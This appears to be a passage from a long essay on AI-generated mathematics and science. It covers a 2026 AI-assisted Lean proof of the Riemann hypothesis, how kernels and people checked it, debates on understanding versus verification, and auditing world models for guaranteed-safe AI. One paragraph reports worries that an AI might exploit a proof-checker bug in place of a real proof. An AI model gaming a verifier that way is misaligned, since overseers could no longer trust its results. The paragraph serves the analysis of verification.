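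The same issue could affect a machine that writes scientific theories. The Scientist AI's prior favours short theories but not clear derivations. A machine could therefore write a compact, well-organised theory and still derive its conclusions in ways that people find very hard to follow, unless its training also rewards clarity in derivations.

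## The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. According to Fukui's *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), the proof consists of 175,187 Lean files totaling 17,374,215 lines. Alpöge released no paper with it, explaining in a four-page note that he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument and thought it wrong to post an enormous document nobody could read.

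Appel and Haken understood the plan of their four colour proof, though nobody could go through all its cases. Alpöge could explain the ideas he started from, but by his own account Claude proposed the decisive step. Mathematicians therefore knew the Riemann hypothesis was true before anyone could fully explain why.

### How the proof works

The zeta function is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

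which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s where the sum itself has no finite value. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all of those other points have real part ½. As Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains, this gives the best possible control over how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value.

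A weighted sum over primes and their powers makes this more concrete. Let Λ(n) be ln p if n is a power of the prime p, and zero otherwise. Then

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y ln y + (1 + γ)y

measures how far the sum, taken over all n up to y, is from its expected value (γ is a constant, about 0.577). Bartosz Naskręcki plots G(y) in his atlas of the proof, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), along with the limits that the hypothesis puts on it. G(y) can never be further than about 0.046√y from ln 2π. When y is a million, the sum is about 12 million, and the hypothesis implies that the error is less than 50.

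A zero with real part greater than ½ would make sums like G(y) repeatedly exceed any upper bound close to √y, so proving such a bound is enough to rule out these zeros. A symmetry of the zeta function then rules out nontrivial zeros with real part less than ½.

The proof gets this upper limit from a determinant, a single number calculated from a square table of numbers. The table comes from automorphic forms, which are functions with a great deal of symmetry, and from theta lifts, operations that turn one such function into another. The proof applies about √x lifts in a row, where x is the length of the prime sum. In the version by Liu (2026), in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, one estimate limits the determinant from above and another limits it from below. Leaving out one further error term and some scaling factors, the two together give

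A − 3L ≤ A − mR + L

where A is the main term, L is an error term, m is the number of lifts and R is essentially G(x)/x. The main terms cancel, leaving mR ≤ 4L. Since m is about √x, R can be at most about 4L/√x, and L grows slowly enough for this to be the limit that the hypothesis needs. The number of lifts was Claude's suggestion, and the inequality shows why it mattered. With many fewer lifts, the limit would have been too weak.

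A reader can follow that outline without being able to prove either estimate, and proving the estimates is most of the work. Liu's account is roughly 700 pages long, of which the four parts on the determinant take up about 550 and the step from the prime sum to the zeros takes up seven.

### Four checks in a day

In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the day after its release. They gave four reasons: the formal statement is correct, the files compile, the files prove that statement, and several independent programs accept the proof.

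Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, had compiled all 175,187 files without an error by the afternoon of the release, as he reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of other people did the same. Sutherland also had Lean list every axiom that the main theorems depend on. Any step that Alpöge and Claude had declared as an axiom instead of proving would have appeared in this list, but it contains only Lean's three standard axioms.

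A theorem called "riemannHypothesis" can compile without being about the Riemann hypothesis, so the community put the accepted statement in a separate file that uses only mathlib. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.

Finally, people exported the proof as a 62-gigabyte file of raw derivations and ran it through several independent kernels. The kernel nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took just over three minutes on 64. Another kernel, lean4lean, checked the compiled files instead and accepted them all, though five long calculations initially hit its default step limit.

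A single kernel may not be enough to check a proof, even though proof assistants are designed to keep the kernel small. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a spike of bugs that people found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving what it was asked to prove. Breitner hasn't seen an AI agent try this without being told to. His more thorough remedy was con-leche, a checker he had only just created when Alpöge released the proof. It comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it can't accept a false proof.

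J. L. Nielsen argued that the proof was invalid because some of its definitions are trivially true. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) responds with an independent build and an audit of which parts of the proof depend on which. The objection fails even if Nielsen is right about the definitions. A lemma about a trivial property may be useless, but the kernel still checks that every later step follows from what the lemmas establish. A trivial definition could undermine the proof only if it appeared in the final theorem, so people had to read that theorem themselves.

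### Twenty lines for people to read

The theorem's statement takes 19 lines of Lean, and the list of axioms brings the total to 24. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains the purpose of each clause by removing it and working out what would change. The line about the zeta function means that any complex number where the function is zero has real part ½, unless it is 1 or a negative even number. Without the clause about negative even numbers, the statement would be false.

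The formal statement excludes 1 because of how Lean works. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and mathlib's construction happens to give −0.977. David Loeffler's first version of the statement didn't exclude 1. Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that if the arbitrary value had been 0, the formal "Riemann hypothesis" would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. Experts settled this long before anyone had a proof, and Fukui argues that they were in effect the proof's referees.

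Alpöge's release also covers Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes of particular forms, such as those that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The statements about these functions came from the release itself, so they needed closer checking. Two of them would be false with "at least 0" in place of "greater than 0".

Fukui describes another safeguard. Sutherland connected the theorem, through separate formal proofs, to equivalent statements that don't mention zeros at all. In one of them, due to Jeffrey Lagarias, the divisors of a whole number n never add up to more than

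Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) ln Hₙ, where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n

For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28 and the limit is about 28.3. Anyone with a calculator can work through examples like this to see what this version means.

This worked because the statement of the Riemann hypothesis was short and mathematicians had agreed on its meaning. Nobody would have vetted most of the statements in a theory of a liver cell in advance, so this part of the work would be far larger.

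### Shortening the proof

On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, published *grh-lean*, a rewrite that proves the same five theorems. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, reports that the compact edition has about 76,000 lines and the readable edition about 300,000. Fukui counts 112,827 lines in the compact edition, of which about 76,000 are code, and finds it about 150 times shorter than the original. Rubinstein also checked the compact edition, and six kernels accepted it.

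| Text | Lines | Reading time at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Original proof | 17.4 million | 16.5 years |
| Readable edition | 300,000 | 104 days |
| Compact edition | 76,000 | 26 days |
| Statement and axioms | 24 | 4 minutes |

Most of the original was therefore unnecessary, as Alpöge suspected. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end". Length was also a poor sign of difficulty in the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude completed in September. That proof has more than 13 million lines, though mathematicians had understood a proof of the theorem for about thirty years.

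The readable edition proves nothing that the compact one doesn't, so most of its extra 224,000 lines are presumably there for the reader. It probably writes out some of the steps that the compact edition automates, since one line of Lean can call a procedure that carries out dozens of them. It probably gives separate arguments where the compact edition uses one very general lemma, because readers have to work out what such a lemma means each time it is applied. It may also state more of the intermediate claims that a proof uses only once, which are common in mathlib.

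If every line takes ten seconds to read, the readable edition takes four times as long as the compact one, so it saves time only if its lines are more than four times quicker to understand. That is plausible, since a dense line of Lean can easily take a minute. Liu worked from the readable edition, while AI agents did the unit-by-unit reading of the compact edition that Fukui mentions, which also suggests that the extra lines help people. A machine rewarded only for brevity would have produced only the compact edition, at 76,000 lines.

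### Accounts for human readers

Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide on 21 November, one day after the release, and a 265-page version the next day. He wrote it with three AI systems, Claude, Codex and Gemini. It shows in detail how the Riemann hypothesis follows from one main inequality about primes, and works through the simplest case in full. It reduces the inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses and proves none of them outright, so a reader learns how the parts of the proof fit together but must trust the Lean code for the hardest ones.

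Other accounts also leave the hardest part to the code. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) lists a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola, who directed Claude in drafting it and states exactly which steps he takes on trust. On 2 December, Holtz published a short derivation of the hypothesis from an average of a prime sum in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026). She shows that it is enough to look at the sum at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. This simplifies the end of the argument, but she says she does not derive the arithmetic bound it needs. Most of the 700 pages in Liu's version are about proving such a bound.

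Liu's account is the most complete. It covers Dirichlet L-functions as well as the zeta function, and he writes that it relies only on published results, without reference to the Lean code. Codex and Claude helped with drafting, reasoning and auditing. Reading it at an hour a page would take almost three months. Liu thanks Kaiwen Jin for finding an error, so at least one other person has read some of it closely.

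Several people have made maps of the proof. Naskręcki's atlas divides it into 14 components and links them to the code, but he checked only some of the steps in the central estimate one by one. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* is a treemap that shows each of the 175,187 files as a rectangle. A classifier predicts each file's area of mathematics, but it agrees with a language model's reading of the file only about half the time. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* traces how the argument moves between fields, but he generated the map automatically and warns that he isn't a mathematician. A specialist can use maps like these to find the part they know about, but the maps don't explain why that part is true.

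### The page counts and the rival proof

Reports have given the proof's length as 250,000 or 60,000 pages. Both figures refer to a prose version, not to the Lean files, and nobody else can check them because Alpöge never published it. He first wrote that it had more than 250,000 pages. According to Landymore, he admitted three days later that this was a joke and that he had been trying to make the text as long as possible. Landymore gives the real length as 60,000 pages. Printing the Lean files at 50 lines a page would take about 350,000 pages. Liu's account has about 700 pages, so none of these numbers measures how long the argument needs to be.

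Another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, had worked on his own proof for more than a decade and released it early because of Anthropic's announcement. He wrote it without AI, and at 940 pages it looked much easier to assess than 17 million lines of code. About ninety people and their coding agents formalised it in Lean. McBurnett reports that they found 293 statements false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument rests on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, so it assumes what it sets out to prove.

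Masullo's readers found the decisive problem in about ten days, while Kempe's mistake went unnoticed for eleven years. They were faster largely because they could have software check each step. But people had to recognise that the remaining step was as hard as the original problem, and they could do that because they could follow Masullo's argument.

### Whether anyone understands the proof

Four days after the release, Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Hundreds of mathematicians came to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof in Cambridge on 1 December, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. By then, specialists could explain the comparison of the two determinant estimates and the choice of √x lifts, but there is much less evidence that any one person understands the whole proof of those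 estimates.

Fukui uses the term "understanding debt" for the gap between knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why it is true. The mathematicians Sahay, Sawin and Silberman have proposed a large public collaboration to reduce this debt, with a human-readable proof as one of its goals. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede dispute that the Lean files count as a proof.

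A person who understands an argument should be able to adapt it, and this proof was adapted quickly. On 29 November, *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (Axiom Math, 2026) extended the method to zeta functions for many other number systems. The extension relies on three published results, and Lean has checked that the new theorems follow from them. Liu released a similar extension the same day, using a different approach. Both extensions keep the comparison of determinants but change what goes into it, so the central idea works outside the problem Claude first used it for.

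This is good evidence that the proof contains a reusable method and isn't a huge search that happened to succeed. It is weaker evidence of human understanding, because AI systems helped write several of these texts, and readers can't tell from a paper drafted with Claude or Codex how much of the adaptation its author could have done alone. A better test would be whether number theorists can predict, without a machine, which other problems the method will solve and where it will fail.

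There is some reason to expect that mathematicians will be able to understand the proof. According to Zador, they have so far found no new kind of mathematics in it. Liu was able to base a complete account on existing literature, so a specialist will recognize the objects in it, though not the way they are arranged. But few people know all the fields involved, and Alpöge himself has said that he has little mastery of some of the automorphic forms that the proof uses.

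### What one case can show

The rewriting cut the proof from millions of lines to less than a hundredth of that length within a week, which shows that a machine's first version can be far longer than necessary. Mathematicians took twenty years to cut the four colour theorem's list of cases by a little more than half. One likely reason for the difference is that the list records separate calculations, while the Riemann proof consists mainly of general estimates that people and machines can reorganise.

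One example can't show how often this will happen. Sernau's group had Anthropic's models and a strong reason to use them, and few problems attract this much attention. OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results in October, and most will never have ninety volunteers or a 700-page exposition. Fukui makes a similar point about the checks, asking whether dozens of people would have lent their computers to an unknown author.

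Shortening a proof is also safer than shortening a scientific theory. Sernau's group could discard more than 99% of the text because a kernel then confirmed that the rest still proved the same five theorems. Someone who cut a ten-million-line theory of the liver cell to 76,000 lines would need to know that the shorter version still made the right predictions, including for a rare drug reaction that might be missing from the test data.

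## Checking a theory and understanding it

Checking a proof shows that its conclusion follows from its assumptions. Someone who also understands the proof can say which assumptions matter, what would change if one of them changed, where else the idea applies and where it stops working. Programs can now check proofs of almost any practical length, so the case for keeping theories comprehensible depends on how valuable these other abilities are.

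### Tests of understanding

In *Mathematical Understanding*, the logician Avigad (2026) proposes treating understanding, which can seem too vague to test, as a collection of abilities. If we ask a teacher what it means that a student understands a subject, the teacher will probably describe the problems the student can solve and the theorems they can apply.

One of Avigad's examples concerns sums of two squares. 5 is 2² + 1² and 13 is 3² + 2², and their product, 65, is also a sum of two squares. This always happens, because

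(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

Anyone who knows school algebra can check this by multiplying out both sides, but the formula seems arbitrary. Avigad's other proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where i² = −1. Each has a norm, a² + b², and the norm of a product is the product of the norms, so if x and y are norms, xy is too.

Both proofs establish the theorem, but a person who has only multiplied out the brackets may struggle with questions like these:

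| Ability | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a what-if question | What happens to 65 = 4² + 7² if we change the sign of d? | The product stays the same, but the squares become 8² + 1² |
| Seeing which assumptions matter | Do a, b, c and d have to be whole numbers? | Not for the formula to hold, only for the new squares to be squares of whole numbers |
| Carrying the idea elsewhere | Is there a similar rule for numbers of the form a² + 2b²? | Yes, if we use √−2 instead of i. For example, 3 × 11 = 33 = 5² + 2 × 2² |
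| Noticing where it stops | Does the rule hold for sums of three squares? | No. 3 and 5 are sums of three squares (5 = 2² + 1² + 0²), but 15 is not |

The questions have to be new to the person, who could otherwise memorise the answers. In an interview with Fortune (2026), Kevin Buzzard suggests the harder test of whether someone could regenerate the result from the idea behind it. He also gives an example of how understanding exposes mistakes. If someone says 131 times 137 is four million, he knows without calculating that this is wrong, because the product of two odd numbers is odd.

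A proof can be short and easy to check without giving people these abilities. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) discusses Don Zagier's one-sentence proof that every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is a sum of two squares. Zagier pairs up the members of a certain finite set and finds exactly one left over, so the set has an odd number of members. Any other pairing must therefore also leave at least one over, and in the second pairing Zagier chooses, a leftover member gives the two squares. Checking this takes only basic facts about sets, but many mathematicians who have checked it still struggle to understand why anyone would choose that set or that first pairing. Henri Poincaré described the same experience more than a century ago, when he wrote that most people want to know why the steps of a proof come in one order and not another.

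### Thurston on the purpose of proof

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the topologist William Thurston made the best-known case for putting understanding first. He argued that mathematicians exist to help people think about mathematics, not to produce theorems. He thought the computer proof of the four colour theorem was controversial because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true and the proof didn't show them why. Doubts about whether it was true, he thought, had little to do with the controversy. He compared this to beginners who print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that the list isn't what they wanted.

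Thurston also thought that mathematics was reliable because people understood it. In his view, people are not very good at checking formal correctness but quite good at spotting weaknesses in an idea. His example was Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts believed because of its main ideas long before anyone could check the details. But Wiles's first version had a serious gap, which took him and Richard Taylor about a year to repair. A kernel would have rejected the faulty step, so this part of Thurston's case is weaker now than it was in 1994.

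Thurston's account of his own career is more persuasive. As a young man he proved several dramatic theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, and within a couple of years people began leaving the field. Colleagues were advising students to stay away because he was "cleaning it out". He thought plenty of good questions remained, but his papers were too hard to learn from and people wanted understanding and credit more than answers. In his next field, he sent out notes in which he tried to convey how he thought, and the mailing list grew to about 1,200 people. This is one man's recollection, and competition from such an exceptional mathematician might explain much of the decline. Even so, it suggests that producing many correct results can reduce the number of people who understand a subject. AI systems could now produce such results in many fields at once.

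*As Thurston Says* contrasts Thurston's view of proof with the views of equally distinguished mathematicians who use digital technology in their work and describe mathematical practice very differently.

### Tao's five stages

Terence Tao takes up Thurston's argument in an essay based on his lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, starts with the simple goal of solving as many problems as possible and keeps finding that it leaves something out. He ends up with five stages:

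1. **Generation.** A person or machine finds a proof.
2. **Verification.** Someone confirms that it is correct, perhaps with a proof assistant.
3. **Exposition.** Someone explains it clearly in writing.
4. **Acceptance.** Other mathematicians digest the result and use it in their own work.
5. **Canonicalization.** The result enters the textbooks, with the best proof instead of the first one and with its links to neighbouring results made clear.

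Tao expects AI systems to generate proofs faster than anyone can verify them, and people to verify proofs faster than anyone can write readable accounts of them. He expects the readable papers to overwhelm volunteer referees, and even the published results to be too numerous to work into a definitive theory. A website that collects the problems of Paul Erdős already has dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has volunteered to vouch for. Some of the people who submitted these proofs said they weren't qualified to vouch for them.

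The Riemann proof passed verification in a day and had several written accounts within two weeks, but few results will attract that much help. Tao thinks canonicalization is the slowest and most valuable stage, and the hardest to speed up with AI.

Better writing by AI systems might not fix the problem at the exposition stage. When people write up a proof, they tend to leave signs of where they struggled, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, and readers learn to slow down there. In a highly polished text, the routine steps and the hard ones look equally easy. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, call proofs "odorless" if they pass every formal check but give readers little insight. An auditor reading a machine's theory would have the same difficulty, because the style wouldn't show which lines need closer checking.

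Tao suggests that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He would call a proof incomplete if nobody could explain it, even if a proof assistant's kernel had accepted it. In the past, a good paper was some evidence that its author understood the subject. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that an AI-generated paper could match it word for word without providing that evidence.

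Weinreich (2026) doubts, in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, that digesting machine proofs can replace writing proofs, because mathematicians come to understand an argument by writing it themselves. His example is the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Anthropic's model Fable found in July. The counterexample is easy to verify by hand, but it is much harder to see where it came from. Tao explained it on his blog, and disclosed that he was reporting ideas he had got from an AI system. Weinreich compares this to a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other.

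The experiments with AI-written code partly support Weinreich, since people found fewer errors in programs they hadn't written. But a novice who passes on moves can't explain them, and someone who passes on a machine's explanation would soon struggle to answer an audience's questions. Tao's test should therefore catch the people Weinreich worries about, as long as they have to answer without the machine.

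### Whether an unread derivation is a proof

De Toffoli and Duede go further than Tao in their essay on the Riemann hypothesis. A proof, they say, differs from other reasons for believing something in that it doesn't depend on testimony, since a mathematician can in principle check it alone. This requires that people can understand the proof and share its ideas. A formal derivation can be correct even if they can do neither. On this view, someone who believes the Riemann hypothesis because Lean accepted 17 million lines has a good reason, but that reason is trust in the software and the people who ran it.

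One reply is that the theorem is true either way and people can work out why later. The day after the release, Romero (2026) wrote in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that it seemed safe to say we now know the hypothesis is true, even without knowing how or why.

This reply is right about certainty. De Toffoli (2024) herself wrote in *Proofs for a Price* that proofs "do not wear their correctness on their sleeve" and that people need help checking them. Mathematicians also rely on testimony for results such as the classification of finite simple groups.

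But checking still requires some understanding, because someone has to know what the formal statement means. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (DeDeo and Duede, 2026) describes an early formal proof of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about primes. Its definition of "prime" was so strict that no number met it, so the theorem was true but applied to nothing. Klowden and Tao imagine an AI system that "disproves" Fermat's Last Theorem by allowing zero, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Mathematicians guard against such mistakes by testing definitions on many examples, which is closer to experiment than to deduction.

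A certificate for a theorem also doesn't certify any particular explanation of it. DeDeo and Duede illustrate this with a faulty version of Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. In this version, if N were the largest prime, then multiplying all the whole numbers up to N and adding one would give a larger prime, because none of the numbers from 2 to N divides the result. But for N = 5 the result is 121, which is 11 × 11. The correct proof shows only that some prime larger than N divides the result. Lean has accepted proofs of Euclid's theorem, but that doesn't make the faulty argument right.

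A machine could give a readable but wrong explanation of a result that a proof assistant's kernel has verified. Checking the explanation against the formal proof can take a lot of work. The formal version of one recent proof has at least 910 statements, while the original paper has 17 theorems, lemmas and similar items.

Whether a checked proof leads to understanding depends on the proof. People and AI systems soon extended the method in the Riemann proof, but every known proof of the four colour theorem still relies on a computer. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, recalls the philosopher Yehuda Rav's imaginary machine PYTHIAGORA, which could decide any mathematical question. Rav argued that mathematicians who received only its answers would lose the methods and connections that proofs contain. A Lean file is much more useful than PYTHIAGORA's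 answers because it also contains the argument, though someone still has to extract it.

*Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) argues that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to serve its purpose in mathematics. For example, Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem was useful even though it was wrong, while the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples is correct but unenlightening.

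De Toffoli and Duede are therefore right that an unread derivation lacks much of what people value in a proof, but it can still establish that a theorem is true. If nobody understands the proof for twenty years, mathematicians go without its insights for that long, but anyone who uses the theorem still gets correct results.

### Understanding theories in science

Scientists can't rely on a kernel in the same way. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn wrote the article that prompted Thurston's essay. In their reply, *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, they wrote that his analysis might fit other sciences better than mathematics, because those sciences have far less effective tools for establishing reliability.

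The philosopher Henk de Regt has proposed that scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Understanding Scientific Understanding* explains. A physicist who knows Newton's law of gravitation can say at once that a planet further from the Sun will feel a weaker pull and take longer to complete an orbit. Someone who can only run a simulation and read the output fails this test, however accurate the simulation is.

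The test depends on who is using the theory. In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, de Regt and Dieks (2003) argue that what counts as intelligible can change over time, so scientists might learn to understand a theory that baffles them today. The review also raises the objection that a made-up story can be intelligible, consistent and compatible with the evidence without explaining anything, so an intelligible theory still needs testing. Scientists may also only partly understand a large theory, and *Beyond explanation* allows for this by treating understanding as a matter of degree. Someone understands a phenomenon better when their picture of what depends on what is more accurate and complete.

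Paul Humphreys, a philosopher who studied computer simulation, called a process **epistemically opaque** to a person at a given time if that person doesn't know all the elements of it that matter for knowledge. It is essentially opaque if the person could never know them all, given the kind of being they are. By this definition, a theory written entirely in plain English can be opaque if it is ten million lines long.

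In 2022 Mario Krenn and his colleagues described three ways AI could help scientists understand the world. It could work as a kind of microscope, revealing things that people can't otherwise observe or calculate. It could inspire people by pointing out surprising results for them to explain. Or it could understand something first and teach it to people, which the researchers said no system could yet do. They proposed testing this last ability by having a human or a machine teach a theory to a person, whom a referee would then examine.

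There is less agreement about how often AI has helped so far. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* quotes Isaac Tamblyn, one of the scientists surveyed, who had seen AI produce results that weren't obvious beforehand but wasn't sure he had gained any general understanding. Stuart, in *Pragmatic Understanding and AI*, argues that AI increases understanding when people use it to improve their own skills. De Regt and three colleagues have since proposed a benchmark for understanding in people and machines, announced in Radboud University's *New publication on Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Understanding*. Its questions cover facts, explanations, and how things would differ in other circumstances. The last kind is the most useful for judging whether a theory is safe to rely on.

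### Why an unread theory is riskier than an unread proof

A kernel can check that a prediction follows from a theory. Only observations can show whether the theory is true of the world, and they cover only the conditions people have tested.

A formula can pass many tests and still be wrong. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every integer n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it equals 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Someone who tested only the first forty values might trust the formula, but someone who examined it would see that it must fail by n = 41, when all three terms are multiples of 41. Mathematicians would require a proof that covers every case, but scientists often have only the tests and their understanding of why the theory should hold.

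Suppose that a machine's theory of the liver includes a rule for a new drug, somewhere among its ten million lines. According to the rule, the level of the drug in the blood, in milligrams per litre, settles at the daily dose in milligrams divided by 125. In fact, an enzyme removes the drug and can only work so fast. If it can remove at most V milligrams a day, and works at half that speed when the level is 4 milligrams per litre, then a daily dose of R milligrams (less than V) leads to a level of

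C = 4R/(V − R)

For most people V is 500. At 20 milligrams a day their level is 0.167, and the machine's rule predicts 0.160, a difference too small to distinguish from measurement error. But one person in 10,000 has a gene that leaves them with 5% of the usual enzyme, so their V is 25. On the same dose, their level is 16, a hundred times what the rule predicts.

A trial with 1,000 people has about a 90% chance of including nobody with the gene, in which case the rule would pass. A kernel would also correctly confirm that the rule predicts 0.160. The machine's bias towards short theories makes things worse by favouring the simpler rule. But a pharmacologist who read the rule would notice that it puts no limit on how fast the liver can work. They would ask what removes the drug and what happens in someone who has less of it, and a laboratory experiment could provide the answer.

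If a proof checker's kernel accepts a proof of a theorem about all whole numbers, the theorem has no exceptions, not even one number in 10,000, even if nobody has read the proof. The main danger is that the formal statement doesn't mean what people think it means, but the statement is usually short enough to read. In an empirical theory ten million lines long, the dangerous mistake could be in any line.

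Reading the theory wouldn't always be enough. The pharmacologist might overlook the rule, just as people in the apartment experiment overlooked an obvious mistake in a formula they could see. And if nobody had discovered the enzyme yet, understanding the whole theory might not reveal the danger. Only a larger or more varied trial would find the people at risk.

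## Keeping theories readable by design, and what it costs

If theories stay short, people can find a false premise in them even when they pass every test, as a pharmacologist could with the rule for the new liver drug.

People who understand a theory can judge how it will behave in conditions nobody has tried. Worden's *AI and World Models* (2026) describes a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up the answers in a huge table of unknown origin. It passes 120 tests, but its next answer could still be wrong, because nothing connects one entry to another. If the program used long multiplication, a reader could see that the method works for every pair of numbers. If the testers picked the pairs at random, they can be 95% confident that the table program fails on fewer than 2.5% of pairs picked the same way, though they can't tell which ones. Worden therefore goes a little too far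 in thinking that the tests support no conclusion about untried cases.

Short theories also let outsiders argue about the assumptions. Some US courts use COMPAS, a secret formula with more than 130 inputs, to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Rudin points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, which many judges may not know. She compares it with three rules that the program CORELS found in data from Florida. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Anyone can read these rules and ask whether being male should count against a defendant.

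### What the auditors of a world model would read

Guaranteed-safe AI probably depends on readable theories more than any other safety proposal does. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with three parts. A world model predicts how the AI's actions would affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification, or at least proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The proof is only about the world as the model describes it, so someone has to judge whether the model is right.

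The auditors could skip the proof itself, because a checking program of a few hundred lines can go through it for them. How much else they would have to read depends on the kind of world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | What people would have to read |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing, because the assumptions are hidden in the training data |
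| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Nothing, though they can test it |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal theories | Enough to see whether it gives due weight to theories scientists already have |
| 3 | Causal theories "fully audited by human domain experts" | All of them |
| 4 | Models that a program has verified against the laws of physics | The laws, the definitions and any measured starting conditions |
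| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | The specification |

Bengio, one of the paper's authors, has an approach that would reach level 2, or level 4 with additional checks. Length matters most at level 3. In one of the paper's examples, an AI that diagnoses diseases would need a world model that describes the human body. If that model took ten million lines, a hundred experts could divide it up and each read a line every ten seconds for eight hours a day, and they would need five weeks to finish. They would still have to work out how their parts interact.

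A simpler model is easier to audit but can weaken the guarantee. Suppose the AI's plan is provably safe in the model for n steps, and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. The plan is then safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For 1,000 steps, this is 90% if ε is 0.0001 but only 37% if ε is 0.001.

People are especially hard to model. Worden argues that a world model has to cover society as well as physics, since much of the harm AI could do depends on how people react. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and very accurate. They suggest listing everything a person might do, without probabilities, and requiring the AI to be safe in every case. For a self-driving car, one entry might be that any pedestrian can step into the road at any moment at up to 3 metres per second. That entry is easy to understand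 and check, but it makes the car very cautious. A pedestrian two metres from the car's path could reach it in two-thirds of a second. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared can stop in that time only if it is travelling below about 17 km/h.

### Limits on length, vocabulary and structure

The most direct way to keep a theory short is to penalise its size. Rudin describes programs that look for the set of rules with the lowest value of

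error + λ × size

where the error is the fraction of cases the rules get wrong and λ is the amount of error people would accept to have one rule fewer. If λ is 0.01, each additional rule has to correct at least 1% of cases.

Unlike the penalty in the Scientist AI's prior, this one doesn't fade as data accumulate. With λ at 0.01, the best theory never has more than 50 rules, because always giving the more common answer to a yes-or-no question is wrong at most half the time. But the penalty also excludes rules about rare dangers. A rule about a gene that one person in 10,000 has can correct at most 0.01% of predictions, so the program would reject it however much data it had. The designers could avoid this by weighting errors by the harm they do. If one missed fatal reaction counted as much as 1,000 ordinary errors, the rule would easily qualify.

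Finding the best short theory can also take a lot of computation. Rudin warns that common methods, which add conditions one at a time, might use 200 conditions when five would be just as accurate. CORELS avoids this by proving that it can skip most of the possible rule lists. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute, but that problem was small compared with modeling a liver cell.

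A fixed vocabulary would stop a machine from filling a short theory with unfamiliar terms. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest favouring theories that a program can translate into natural language and back with very little error. A strict ban on new terms would also rule out useful ones. A new concept slowed Lage and colleagues' readers about as much as six extra lines did, so a designer might allow a new term only if it shortens the theory by at least six lines. The threshold could be lower for terms that specialists will use for years.

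A modular structure lets people read one part at a time. In a generalised additive model, each variable has its own curve and the prediction is the sum of the curves' values. Some versions add a surface for each important pair of variables:

f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

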